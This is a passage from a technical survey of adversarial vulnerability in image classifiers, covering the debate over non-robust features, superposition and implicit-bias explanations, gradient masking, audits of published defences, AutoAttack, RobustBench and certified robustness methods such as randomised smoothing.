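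The most serious challenge came from Nakkiran's *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (2019). He trained a target network and ten others with the same design but different random starting weights. He then searched for perturbations that made the target choose a particular wrong label while the other ten still chose the right one. If attacks had to use a pattern in the data, this search should have failed, because the other ten networks would have learned the pattern too. With a perturbation budget of 8/255, it succeeded 98.6% of the time, almost as often as ordinary PGD. The resulting examples made a newly trained network choose the intended wrong label only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for PGD.

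Nakkiran then repeated the shifted-label experiment. A network trained on ordinary PGD examples classified 23.7% of natural images correctly, but one trained on his examples classified only 2.5% correctly and gave the shifted label to 75.9%. His perturbations had fooled the target network without adding anything that another network could learn from.

Nakkiran also built a dataset with no fragile pattern in it. The task is to tell all-black images from all-white ones, with a little noise in the pixels and the wrong label on about 10% of the training images. A simple linear rule solves it and tolerates enormous perturbations. But a deep network trained until it had memorised nearly all the labels, including the wrong ones, changed its answer on almost every test image after a change of 0.01 per pixel value. The same network was robust when he stopped training after one pass through the data.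 The fragility here came from overfitting, which means learning accidents of the training set.

Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had claimed only that some adversarial examples use real patterns, and that removing bugs will therefore not remove the vulnerability. They also pointed out that Nakkiran's examples did not transfer and that a new network learned nothing from them, which strengthens the link between transfer and useful features. On this reading, the two sides are compatible, and the dispute is about what proportion of adversarial examples use real patterns.

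### How much of each kind?

Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, tried to measure what share of adversarial examples alter real patterns in the data and what share exploit blind spots of one particular network. They repeated the original experiments on CIFAR-10 and got similar results, with 62.0% accuracy on natural images after training on random labels and 33.4% after training on shifted ones. Then, for each network they attacked, they trained four more copies from different random starting weights. If a perturbation also changed the copies' outputs a lot, they took it to have altered a real pattern. If the copies' outputs barely changed, they classed the example as an adversarial bug, their term for a blind spot of a single network.

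The mixture depended on the budget. At 3/255, about 40% of the successful attacks on an ordinary network changed the copies' outputs by less than a tenth of the usual difference between natural images of the two classes. At 8/255, 0.2% did. Small attacks often exploit bugs, while attacks at the standard budget almost always alter patterns that the copies share. The measure has a weakness, because networks of the same design might share mistakes for reasons other than a pattern in the photographs, such as how they pack many features into limited space. Crawford and colleagues support the measure with Nakkiran's test, in which networks learn almost nothing useful from examples that fail to transfer.

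The two kinds of adversarial example also respond differently to random changes in the image. After random flips, crops, small rotations and colour changes, 95% of ordinary PGD examples kept their wrong label, but about 86% of examples made to fool only one network returned to the correct label. Bugs lie in narrow, sharply curved regions, so a slight change can move the image out of them.

This suggests that training could remove bugs separately, and Crawford and colleagues tested sharpness-aware minimisation, which may do so. The method looks for weights at which the loss stays low even if the weights change slightly. At 3/255 it reduced the share of bug-like attacks from about 40% to 16%. But the average perturbation needed to alter a shared pattern remained at about 3/255, compared with 13/255 for an adversarially trained network. At 8/255 the network's robust accuracy was still below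 1%. As Engstrom and colleagues had predicted, fixing the bugs left the network relying on the same brittle features.

### Do the patterns matter to other kinds of training?

All of this evidence concerns networks trained to predict labels. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* that a truly useful feature should also help a network that learns in some other way. They point out that a network will learn to predict a label from a meaningless mark added to every picture of one class, even though the mark is not a real property of the objects.

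Li and colleagues compared label prediction with three methods that learn from pictures without labels. Contrastive learning trains a network to give similar outputs for different versions of the same picture, masked image modelling trains it to fill in hidden patches, and diffusion trains it to remove added noise. The researchers trained networks by each method on datasets filtered to keep either robust or non-robust features, then fitted a simple linear classifier to what the networks had learned. They scored each result as a fraction of the accuracy the same method reached with natural images.

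On Tiny-ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, non-robust features scored 0.645 with label prediction but only 0.141 with diffusion training and 0.074 with contrastive learning. Robust features scored 0.880, 0.861 and 0.775 in the same three settings. Adversarial examples also transferred well between different architectures trained to predict labels, but poorly between networks trained by different methods, even with the same architecture. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to one training method.

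Their result narrows the claim of Ilyas and colleagues without overturning it. The patterns still predict labels on photographs the network has never seen, which is all the original definition requires. But if other training methods barely use these patterns, they are not general facts about how things look, and the training objective contributes more to the fragility than the photographs alone. Changing the objective is not enough to make networks robust, because Li and colleagues found that all four methods produced networks with little or no robustness when trained on natural images.

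They also cast doubt on the filtered dataset of the first experiment. Under AutoAttack at 4/255, networks trained on robust features had little robust accuracy, with 0.23% for the worst of the four methods. Li and colleagues concluded that robust features are not enough to make a network robust. Crawford and colleagues found the same shortfall, with 2.0% robust accuracy at 8/255 compared with 61.6% for adversarial training. But most successful attacks on their network altered shared patterns and were not bugs. In their view, ordinary training had rebuilt non-robust features from the filtered pictures, because robust features are themselves largely made of non-robust ones. If so, filtering the data is not enough to make a network robust, because the training procedure still determines which features the network extracts.

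### Texture and shape

Piekniewski's complaint that networks respond to texture and ignore form is a separate issue from patterns people cannot see, because many textures, such as fur, are visible. He was largely right about the networks of his day. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues, 2019) compared people and networks on cue-conflict images, which combine the shape of one object with the surface of another, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. Among answers that matched either the shape or the surface, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time, ResNet-50 chose it 22.1% of the time, and VGG-16, the network that Piekniewski had attacked, chose it 17.2% of the time.

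The cause he proposed is less well supported. When Geirhos and colleagues trained the same ResNet-50 design on a version of ImageNet with the original textures replaced by painting styles, it classified images by shape about 81% of the time. Larger models have also shifted toward shape without this change to their training images. *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (Dehghani, Djolonga and colleagues, 2023) reports a shape bias of 87% for its largest model, which is still feedforward and learns by gradient descent.

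Greater shape bias has not made networks resistant to small perturbations. Ilyas and colleagues note that removing texture from the training pictures improved performance on certain corruptions, but those are not adversarial perturbations. CLIP, a large model trained on pictures and their captions, relies more on shape than the older ImageNet networks do. Yet Mao, Geng and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Zero-shot Adversarial Robustness for Large-Scale Models*, found that imperceptible perturbations greatly reduce its accuracy. Adversarial training does seem to increase reliance on shape, as Zhang and Zhu (2019) found in *Interpreting Adversarially Trained Convolutional Neural Networks*. A cue-conflict test shows which of two visible cues a network relies on more, but a network that relies more on the outline of a cat may still give weight to faint patterns that an attacker can reverse.

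## Does the way networks learn and store features make them fragile?

Nakkiran's black and white images contained no fragile pattern, yet a network trained on them became fragile, so some of the fragility must come from what training builds inside the network. Researchers have proposed two main explanations. One is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions. The other is implicit bias, the tendency of gradient descent to settle on one kind of solution among the many that fit the training data.

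### How stored features interfere

Each layer of a network turns an image into a list of numbers, its activations. The list is a point in a space with one dimension per number. Researchers who study the inner workings of networks often assume that each feature, such as the presence of fur, has its own direction in this space. If an image contains feature i to the degree aᵢ, and vᵢ is that feature's direction, the activations are the sum

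h = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₘvₘ.

To find out how strongly feature j is present, a later layer measures how far h extends along vⱼ. With every direction scaled to length 1, the reading is

vⱼ · h = aⱼ + the sum, over every other feature i, of aᵢ(vⱼ · vᵢ).

Everything after aⱼ is interference. It vanishes if all the directions are at right angles to each other, but a space can hold only as many such directions as it has dimensions. If a network stores more features than that, some of their directions must overlap. For example, ResNet-18, a common ImageNet classifier, computes 1,000 class scores from 512 numbers.

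Overlap does little harm as long as few features are present in any one image. Suppose that a target feature overlaps 100 others by 0.05 each. A picture that contains three of them at full strength, 1, adds 0.15 to the target's reading, and the network can learn to treat any reading below 0.2 as zero. An attacker can instead push all 100 features by 0.1 each:

100 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.5.

That is well above the threshold, although each push contributes only 0.005. Pushing the target itself by 0.1 would have added only 0.1, and 100 pushes in random directions would typically have added or removed about 0.05. Goodfellow and colleagues' linear account uses the same arithmetic, with pixels instead of features.

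### Evidence from toy models

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, proposed that attackers can exploit this interference. They used a toy network that compresses a list of features into fewer numbers and then reconstructs the list. Its vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed, and closely followed the number of features stored per dimension. They acknowledged that some compelling theories of adversarial examples don't involve superposition.

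Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, took the idea further and suggested that superposition may be the primary cause. Their toy network compresses 100 features into 20 hidden units and is trained to reconstruct all 100. The network shows no superposition when every feature is present in every input, but it stores more features as they become rarer. Gorton and Lewis trained 30 such networks, varying how often each feature appeared from every input to a tenth of them. They attacked each network with input changes a tenth as long as the average input. Vulnerability rose with the number of features per dimension, except for one dip where the networks had arranged their features in opposite pairs.

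Making features rarer also changes the inputs, so the comparison does not fully isolate the effect of superposition. Gorton and Lewis think this change would hide the effect, because an input with fewer active features gives an attacker fewer routes through the network. They also ran the experiment in the other direction, training networks on a mixture of clean and attacked inputs, and found that these networks stored fewer features per dimension. In one pair they examined closely, the ordinary network had about twice as much interference as the robust one. Many of the robust networks resisted attack better than expected from their remaining superposition, which suggests that the arrangement of the features matters as well as their number.

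### Looking for superposition in a real network

In the toy network the experimenter chooses the features, but nobody has a list of the features in a real network, so Gorton and Lewis used sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to approximate a layer's activations for each image as a sum of a few directions from a long list. Training adjusts the list to bring these sums as close as possible to the original activations. Each direction on the list is then a candidate feature. If a layer packs in more features, an autoencoder limited to a fixed number of directions per image should reconstruct its activations less accurately.

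Gorton and Lewis trained autoencoders on four ImageNet versions of ResNet-18, one ordinary and three that other researchers had adversarially trained with L2 budgets of 1, 3 and 5. The autoencoders reconstructed the more robust networks more accurately, whether they were allowed 8, 16 or 32 directions. Attacks also activated more candidate features. In the network's last stage, an average clean image activated 126 of them, a PGD image 351 and an FGSM image only 128. The PGD increase is what one would expect if attacks work by pushing many unrelated features at once, but the FGSM result doesn't fit that explanation as well.

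This evidence is indirect. A robust network might be easier to reconstruct simply because it ignores faint patterns and so has less to store. The brittle patterns would then cause the fragility, and the extra superposition would be a by-product. Shi, Li and colleagues also object in their survey, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), that nobody has tested what else might affect the reconstruction error. Gorton and Lewis acknowledge that they cannot change the amount of superposition in a real network to see whether its robustness changes as a result.

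Bereska and colleagues (2025) used a different measure and got a different result. In *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, they estimated the number of stored features from how widely activity spreads across an autoencoder's directions. They reasoned that if superposition causes the vulnerability, adversarial training should always reduce superposition. It did when the task strained the network's capacity, but the number of features could rise when the task was simple and the network had spare capacity.

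### Predicting the attack

*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2026) works out what an attack on overlapping features should look like. In its artificial task, each input is a list of pieces of evidence for k classes, and the correct label is the class with the largest total. A linear network must compress the list into m numbers, where m is less than k, and recover the class scores from them. The researchers can recompute the correct label after any change to the input, so they count an attack as successful only if it changes the network's answer but not the correct one.

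Let W be the weights that turn the input into the m numbers, and let wₛ and wₜ be the directions along which the network reads evidence for the original class s and the target class t. A change δ to the input raises the score of t relative to that of s by

δ · Wᵀ(wₜ − wₛ).

Among all changes of a given Euclidean length, the one that raises it most points the same way as the second factor, so the best attack is

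δ ∝ Wᵀ(wₜ − wₛ).

In the trained networks, evidence for a class was added along nearly the same direction used to read it. If wᵢ is that direction for class i, the best attack from source label s to target label t therefore changes the evidence for every class i in proportion to the overlap wᵢ · (wₜ − wₛ), even if class i is unrelated to either label.

Stevinson and colleagues illustrate this with three classes in two dimensions. Class 1 has the direction (1, 0) and class 2 has (0, 1), so an attack from class 1 to class 2 follows (−1, 1). If class 3 has the direction (0.71, 0.71), its overlap with the attack is zero, and the attack doesn't change the evidence for class 3. If class 3 has the direction (0.71, −0.71) instead, the overlap is −1.41, and the attack changes the evidence for class 3 more than for class 1 or class 2.

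PGD attacks closely matched the predicted direction, with cosine similarities of 0.92 to 0.97, compared with 0.00 for random changes. A cosine similarity of 1 means two directions are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated. The match is weaker evidence for superposition than it seems, because the formula is the gradient of a linear network, and PGD follows the gradient. The formula would also hold without any overlap between classes. Shi and colleagues likewise note that the formula alone does not show that superposition causes the vulnerability.

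The control experiments are stronger evidence. When Stevinson and colleagues gave the network as many dimensions as classes, it learned directions at right angles to each other, and all 1,000 attempted attacks failed. Crowding also mattered more than the number of classes. Robust accuracy was 11.1% with eight classes in two dimensions, but 87.2% with ten classes in five dimensions.

The same experiments suggest why attacks transfer between networks. Networks tend to arrange features that often occur together so that they interfere as little as possible. When the evidence for each class appeared independently, separately trained networks learned different arrangements, and attacks made on one fooled another only 5% of the time. The rate was 33% when classes appeared in pairs, and 98% when the researchers linked all the classes in a ring, with neighbours tending to appear together. The ring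 almost completely determined how the features were arranged. Two networks may still differ by a rotation of the whole space, but a rotation doesn't change any of the overlaps between features, so the best attack stays the same.

Ilyas and colleagues also attribute the transfer of attacks between networks to the data, but specifically to brittle patterns that different networks learn from the same photographs. According to Stevinson and colleagues, networks share an arrangement of features, and no individual feature has to be brittle. Some of the attacks that Crawford and colleagues interpreted as altering real patterns may therefore have exploited a shared arrangement instead.

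### The test on photographs

For real images, Stevinson and colleagues used vision transformers, which divide a picture into patches and compute how the patches relate to one another. They trained these networks on CIFAR-10 with a narrow layer of two to ten numbers just before the ten class scores. For each successful attack, they used the overlaps in the final weights to predict its side effects on the eight classes other than the original and the target. They then compared the predictions with how strongly the altered pixels pushed towards or away from each of those classes. An attack that turned a truck into a car, for example, also pushed away from "horse" and towards "ship". The table gives averages at a budget of 2/255.

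| Width of narrow layer | Average overlap between classes | Correlation of predicted and measured side effects | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.89 | 57.6% | 11.5% |
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.81 | 78.2% | 12.9% |
| 5 | 0.23 | 0.59 | 87.5% | 13.4% |
| 10 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 89.1% | 13.8% |

The narrower the layer, the better the overlaps predicted the form of the attack, and the trend held on three other image datasets and with two other network designs. Weight decay, a common technique that pulls weights towards zero during training, had a similar effect even without a deliberately narrow layer, in a transformer whose layers were 384 numbers wide. As Stevinson and colleagues strengthened the weight decay, the number of dimensions the network effectively used fell from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79.

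The last column is harder for this account to explain. Widening the layer removed four-fifths of the overlap between classes but raised accuracy under attack by only about two percentage points. Stevinson and colleagues cite this small gain as evidence that the fragility is not just a lack of capacity, because accuracy on blurred and noisy pictures rose with clean accuracy, from 50.2% to 77.2%. But the small gain also implies that overlap between classes in the last layer is not the main reason these networks fail. Overlap between unlabelled features in earlier layers might be, but the researchers largely leave that question to future work.

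They conclude that superposition is sufficient to make a network vulnerable but not necessary, and that it may be the main cause of vulnerability where capacity is tight and matter less elsewhere. Shi and colleagues similarly argue that the controlled experiments link shared directions to vulnerability, but that how common the mechanism is in ordinary deep networks remains unresolved.

### A robust network that training does not find

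A large network can fit its training examples with many different settings of its weights, and the implicit bias of gradient descent influences which one training reaches. Theorists have mostly studied this bias as a benefit, because it seems to explain why huge networks do well on new examples instead of just memorising old ones. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, proved that it can also make networks fragile. Their theorem covers two-layer networks and attacks on the training examples themselves.

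Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, extended the result to new examples. Their data are points in d dimensions that form k clusters. The cluster centres lie at a distance of √d from the origin and are nearly at right angles to one another. Each cluster belongs to one of two classes, much as "animal" might cover separate clusters of cats, dogs and birds. The clusters have to be far apart for the question of robustness to make sense, since no classifier can be robust where the two classes almost touch.

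Frei and colleagues first show that a robust network exists for these data. It has one unit per cluster, and each unit responds only to points near its cluster's centre. An attacker must move a typical point by more than √d/8 to change this network's answer.

They then show that training leads to a less robust solution. They analyse gradient descent in the limit of infinitely small steps and assume that it reaches a low enough loss to label every training example correctly. The weights then approach a solution that classifies almost all new points correctly but gives the wrong answer after a change of about √(d/k). The more clusters there are, the further this falls short of the robustness that is possible. Making the network wider does not help. The data do not rule out robustness, because when the clusters are tight, copying the label of the nearest training example would be robust.

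The theorem also reproduces two familiar observations. The damaging change is the same for nearly every point, except that its sign depends on the class, like the universal perturbations that fool a real network on many pictures. It also works on every network that this kind of training could produce, so it transfers between them.

### Feature averaging

Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Averaging*, describe the structure of the fragile network. They study nearly the same data, with the cluster centres exactly at right angles, and follow gradient descent for a finite number of steps from small random weights. They prove that each hidden unit ends up pointing at the average of all the cluster centres in one class. The network doesn't learn to tell the clusters within a class apart, because the two-class labels don't require it to.

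Take 10,000 dimensions and 100 clusters, 50 in each class. Each centre is then 100 units from the origin and about 141 units from every other centre. An averaging network adds up a point's resemblance to the 50 positive centres and subtracts its resemblance to the 50 negative ones. A point at one of the positive centres scores 1 for its own cluster and 0 for the rest. The attacker now moves the point by one unit along each of the 100 centre directions, away from every positive centre and towards every negative one. Each move lowers the score by 0.01, so together they cancel it:

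1 − 100 × 0.01 = 0.

The combined change has a Euclidean length of √100, or 10, and going any further makes the network give the wrong answer. In Frei and colleagues' robust network, moves of one unit are too small to activate the neurons for the other clusters, so the attacker has to move the point 50 units directly away from its own centre.

As in the superposition example, 100 small pushes add up, but here the features are at right angles and do not overlap. They become a weakness because the same unit responds to all of them. Li, Pan and colleagues conjecture that real networks do something similar in more complicated ways, combining many robust, local features into a single non-robust one.

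An older geometric explanation also attributes fragility to where training places the boundary between classes. In 2016, Tanay and Griffin argued that a boundary can tilt in directions in which natural images hardly vary. The tilt barely reduces accuracy, but it can bring the boundary very close to the images, and they attributed the most severe cases to overfitting. Feature averaging can cause fragility without this tilt. In the example above, the boundary runs directly between the averages of the two classes, but it is still fragile because a single flat boundary cannot stay far from 100 clusters that all lie in different directions.

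### Finer labels as a remedy

Li, Pan and colleagues prove that better labels can prevent averaging. If every training example is labelled with its cluster and the network must tell all k clusters apart, gradient descent aligns each unit with a single cluster centre. The network can then solve the original two-class problem by adding up the cluster probabilities within each class and comparing the totals. This classifier withstands changes of the order of √d, which is the best possible for these data up to a constant factor.

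Finer labels alone do not guarantee robustness. Li, Pan and colleagues construct a network that identifies every cluster correctly but is still fragile. Because of its implicit bias, gradient descent instead learns a robust network from fine labels, though it learns a fragile one from coarse labels.

They tested the remedy on real images by training ResNet-18 networks with either two labels or ten. For CIFAR-10 the two labels were groups of five classes, and for MNIST they were odd and even digits. On both datasets, the networks trained with ten labels were more robust on the two-label task under PGD attacks with an L2 budget.

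The improvement is only relative, though. Ordinary CIFAR-10 networks trained on all ten labels are still fragile, and so are ImageNet classifiers trained on 1,000. A defender of the theory could answer that "cat" is also a coarse label, which covers ears, paws and many poses. Li, Pan and colleagues cite earlier studies in which labels for the parts of objects substantially improved robustness.

The theorems also assume conditions very different from those in image recognition. Li, Pan and colleagues train only the first of the network's two layers, and their proof requires the number of dimensions to grow at least as fast as the tenth power of the number of clusters. Ignoring constants, ten clusters would need ten billion dimensions. They say this requirement may be stricter than necessary, and they observed averaging in a simulation with ten clusters and 3,072 dimensions. They also observed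 it on CIFAR-10, but there they retrained only the last two layers of a network that had already learned the ten classes. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir list deeper networks and other training methods as open problems. The theorems prove that gradient descent alone can cause fragility, but they do not show how much of a real classifier's fragility it causes.

### Compression, the optimiser or the labels

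If superposition is the main cause, networks are fragile because they compress many features into fewer dimensions. Gorton and Lewis argue that superposition lets a network behave like a much larger one, so making it robust would mean giving up some of that capacity. Larger networks would not necessarily avoid this problem, because they also learn more features, and Stevinson and colleagues expect superposition to persist as networks grow. Bereska and colleagues' results suggest that the trade-off is less strict when a network has spare capacity. The problem would not be specific to feedforward networks, which Piekniewski blames, because a recurrent system that stored more features than it had dimensions would also have overlapping features.

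The theorems on implicit bias give more support to his suspicion of current training methods. On the data Frei and colleagues study, ordinary training provably fails to find a robust network. Even a two-layer feedforward network can represent the robust solution, so the design is not at fault. Gradient descent alone is not at fault either, because it finds a robust solution once the labels are fine-grained enough. Adversarial training also uses gradient descent, and it makes networks more robust by changing only the loss.

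Blaming the labels is the explanation most favourable to the current paradigm, because people could supply better labels and keep the networks and the training method. In practice, it is hard to know which labels to supply. In the theorem the clusters are given in advance, but nobody has a complete list of the features that make a photograph a picture of a cat. Even if annotators mark ears and paws, at considerable expense, an attacker may still find a combination of features they did not think to separate.

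## How can anyone tell whether a defence works?

To confirm that a network is robust on one picture, a tester would have to show that no permitted change to the picture fools it. With a limit of 8/255, each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image can take up to 17 brightness levels, which gives about 10 to the power of 3,780 versions. No one knows an efficient way to check them all. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) notes that the problem is NP-hard even for single-layer networks.

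Testers therefore rely on attacks, which give only an upper bound because a failed attack does not prove that a picture is safe. A mathematical proof has the opposite limitation. It can guarantee that some pictures are safe, but it may fail to cover others that are safe too. The true figure lies between the two:

certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack.

### Gradients that mislead the attacker

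A defence causes gradient masking when it deprives attackers of useful gradients without removing the adversarial examples. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) describes three ways a defence's design can do this.

A defence may include a step that has no usable derivative. Thermometer encoding, for example, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A slight change in brightness usually leaves the row unchanged, but crossing a threshold changes a digit. The derivative is therefore zero or undefined everywhere, even though the network's answer still depends on the brightness.

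Other defences use randomness, such as resizing each picture at random before classifying it. The gradient an attacker computes for one size may be wrong for the next. A third group passes the picture through a network many times in a loop. Backpropagation then multiplies so many factors that the gradient shrinks almost to zero or becomes extremely large.

Masking is often unintentional, and it tends to produce results that would make no sense if the attack were working properly. Athalye and colleagues list five warning signs:

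- An attack with one step succeeds more often than an attack with many.
- A black-box attack succeeds more often than a white-box attack, although the white-box attacker has strictly more information.
- Some pictures resist even when the attacker may change them without limit. Such an attacker could simply replace the picture with another one.
- Random guessing within the budget finds adversarial examples where a gradient attack finds none.
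- A much larger budget does not raise the success rate.

The original tests of thermometer encoding showed one of these signs. Combined with adversarial training, the network scored 80% under the designers' white-box attack but only 67% on adversarial images they had made on a different network.

The absence of all five signs is only weak evidence that a defence works. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) object that researchers had begun to treat the list as a sufficient test, although it does not cover every case of masking. The loss curve and the stability of gradient directions during an attack are also unreliable guides. Durgule found that both were similar in adversarially trained networks with substantially different robust accuracies.

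### Two audits of published defences

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2018, whose designers had claimed white-box robustness without proving it. Seven relied on masked gradients, and they broke six of these completely and one partially while staying within each defence's threat model. The other two were forms of adversarial training, and they could not push the accuracy of either below what its designers had claimed.

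The audit relied on adaptive attacks, which an attacker designs after the defence is final, with full knowledge of how it works and limited only by the threat model. If a step in the defence has no derivative, the attacker can estimate the gradient from a smooth function that behaves similarly. If the defence is random, the attacker can average over many random draws. The designers of the random-resizing defence had dismissed an attack over a larger set of random choices as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues carried one out, and accuracy fell from 32.8% to zero.

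Almost no designers tested their own defences with adaptive attacks in 2017, but nearly all did by 2020. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) audited thirteen more defences in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*. They chose defences from leading conferences to illustrate different strategies, and reported every one they selected. They substantially weakened all thirteen, using only well-known tools and attacks simpler than the designers' own.

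Many of the designers' attacks had optimised for the wrong goal. One defence used a separate detector for each class to confirm the main classifier's answer. To get past it, an attacker has to fool only the detector for the class the classifier names, but the designers' attack also targeted the other detectors, which weakened it. With a better objective, Tramèr and colleagues reduced robust accuracy from 30% to 11%. They had expected this defence to hold because its designers seemed to have done everything right.

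The table shows three defences that designers had combined with adversarial training, all on CIFAR-10 at a budget of about 8/255.

| Addition to adversarial training | Accuracy under designers' attack | Accuracy after audit | Auditors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | 80% | 30% | Athalye and colleagues |
| Only the strongest units in each layer stay active | 50.0% | 0.16% | Tramèr and colleagues |
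| Random masking and reconstruction of the picture | about 50% | 32% | Tramèr and colleagues |

Networks trained with adversarial training alone kept more than 40% accuracy in comparable tests, so each addition made the network less robust. This is probably because adversarial training teaches a network to resist only the attacks used in training, and masked gradients weaken those attacks, so the network never learns to resist strong ones.

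These failures are evidence against particular defences, and Tramèr and colleagues do not claim that the underlying ideas are worthless. When they removed the masking and reconstruction step from one network trained without adversarial examples, they still could not reduce its accuracy below 10% with perturbations of up to 8/255. The survival of adversarial training matters more for the dispute over the paradigm. It includes the attack in the training objective, as Mądry and colleagues proposed, while most of the broken defences changed the input or the network and kept the objective the same.

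### A standard test

Tramèr and colleagues conclude that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, because each must be tailored to the defence it targets. A standard test can still catch weak claims with little effort. Croce and Hein (2020) introduced one such test, AutoAttack, in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. It needs no tuning and counts a picture as robust only if all four of its attacks fail.

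The first attack is a version of PGD that sets its own step size. It begins with steps twice as large as the budget, halves them when progress stalls, and resumes from the best image so far. This prevents the common mistake of choosing a poor step size, which can make a network look more robust than it is.

The second attack uses the same search with a different objective. A designer can multiply all of a network's logits by 1,000 without changing a single label, but the gradient of the usual cross-entropy loss then all but vanishes. Croce and Hein replace that loss with a ratio. In its basic form, with z for the logits and y for the correct label, the attacker maximises

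−(z_y − highest other logit) / (highest logit − third-highest logit).

Multiplying every logit by the same number leaves this ratio unchanged. One CIFAR-10 defence had 89.5% accuracy against the cross-entropy search but 0.0% against a search using a version of the ratio that targets chosen wrong labels.

The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest change that produces a wrong label, instead of the highest loss within the budget. The fourth, Square Attack, makes random changes and keeps those that help. It uses no gradients, so masking them offers no protection. On a version of the defence that keeps only the strongest units active, FAB failed on every picture. The better of the two PGD searches left 32.3% accuracy, and Square Attack left 20.4%. Together, the four attacks reduced accuracy to 18.5%.

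Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models without random components. For 48 of them, they measured lower robust accuracy than the designers had reported, and for the other the difference was 0.03 percentage points. Thirteen models lost more than 10 points, and eight of those lost more than 30. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network fell from 47.0% to 44.0%. Croce and Hein present AutoAttack as a minimum test, not the strongest possible attack. One defence scored 18.5% in their test, but Tramèr and colleagues reduced it to 0.16% with an attack designed for it.

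RobustBench, a public leaderboard, made this test a common standard. Croce and colleagues fixed the budgets at 8/255 in L-infinity and 0.5 in L2 for CIFAR-10, and at 4/255 in L-infinity for ImageNet. They run AutoAttack on submitted models, flag results that may be unreliable, and publish a lower figure if anyone finds a stronger attack. They exclude models that have zero gradients, use random components or solve an optimisation problem for each image, because no standard test is reliable for these. The leaderboard is easier to trust as a result, but some defences based on generative models need separate tests.

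*VanillaBench* (2026) describes RobustBench as the most widely used benchmark of its kind but points out that it lists no undefended networks for comparison. Readers who look up a model's robustness therefore can't see how much clean accuracy its designers gave up to achieve it.

### Proof instead of search

Certified defences avoid the contest between attackers and defenders. They give each answer a radius, and no change to the picture within that radius can alter the answer. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) stress in *Lipschitz Thinking* that a certificate guarantees that the answer is stable, not that it is correct. A network that confidently mistakes a cat for a dog may have a certificate for that mistake. Certified accuracy therefore counts only pictures that the network classifies correctly and whose radius is at least as large as the attack budget.

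The most direct way to prove robustness is to express the network and the permitted changes as a set of constraints and have a solver search for a permitted change that causes an error. On small problems, the proven accuracy can come very close to the accuracy measured under attack. Croce and Hein cite an MNIST network with a proven robust accuracy of at least 93.32% at a budget of 0.3. AutoAttack left it with 93.96%, so the true figure must lie between the two. Exact checking takes far too long for large networks.

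Randomised smoothing works with a network of any size. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, add random noise to many copies of a picture, classify every copy and take the most common answer. The noise in each pixel value follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If the network gives the leading class with probability p_A and the runner-up with probability p_B, the answer cannot change within an L2 radius of

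R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) about −1.28. With σ at 0.5, or half the brightness range, and probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1,

R = 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) ≈ 0.64.

The guarantee holds because a small change to the picture shifts the cloud of noisy copies by only a fraction of its width. Cohen and colleagues prove that the worst case is a flat boundary at right angles to the shift. Even then, a shift of 0.64 in this example only reduces the leading class from 90% of the copies to 50%. The proof assumes nothing else about the network, and no larger radius can be guaranteed without more information.

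A radius of 0.64 is small for a full-size photograph. Spread evenly over the 150,528 values of a 224 by 224 image, it allows a change of less than half a brightness step per value. RobustBench's ImageNet budget allows four steps per value, which gives an L2 length of about 6.1. Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet results fall quickly as the radius grows:

| L2 radius | Certified accuracy | Clean accuracy of the same classifier |
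|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

More noise gives larger certified radii but hides more of the picture, which lowers accuracy on unattacked images. Smoothing is also slow, since every answer requires many passes through the network. Because the probabilities are estimated from a sample of noisy copies, the certificate holds only with high probability.

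Lipschitz-bounded networks need just one pass. A network's Lipschitz constant L is a limit on how much its scores can change per unit of change in the picture. If the top score leads the runner-up by some margin, then for the L2 norm

certified radius = margin / (√2 · L).

If L is 1 and the lead is 0.6, the radius is about 0.42. For an ordinary network L is unknown, and the simplest estimate, which multiplies the limits for all the layers, is usually far too high to give a useful radius. Designers therefore build each layer so that it cannot enlarge a change, which keeps L at 1 or below, and train the network to produce large leads.

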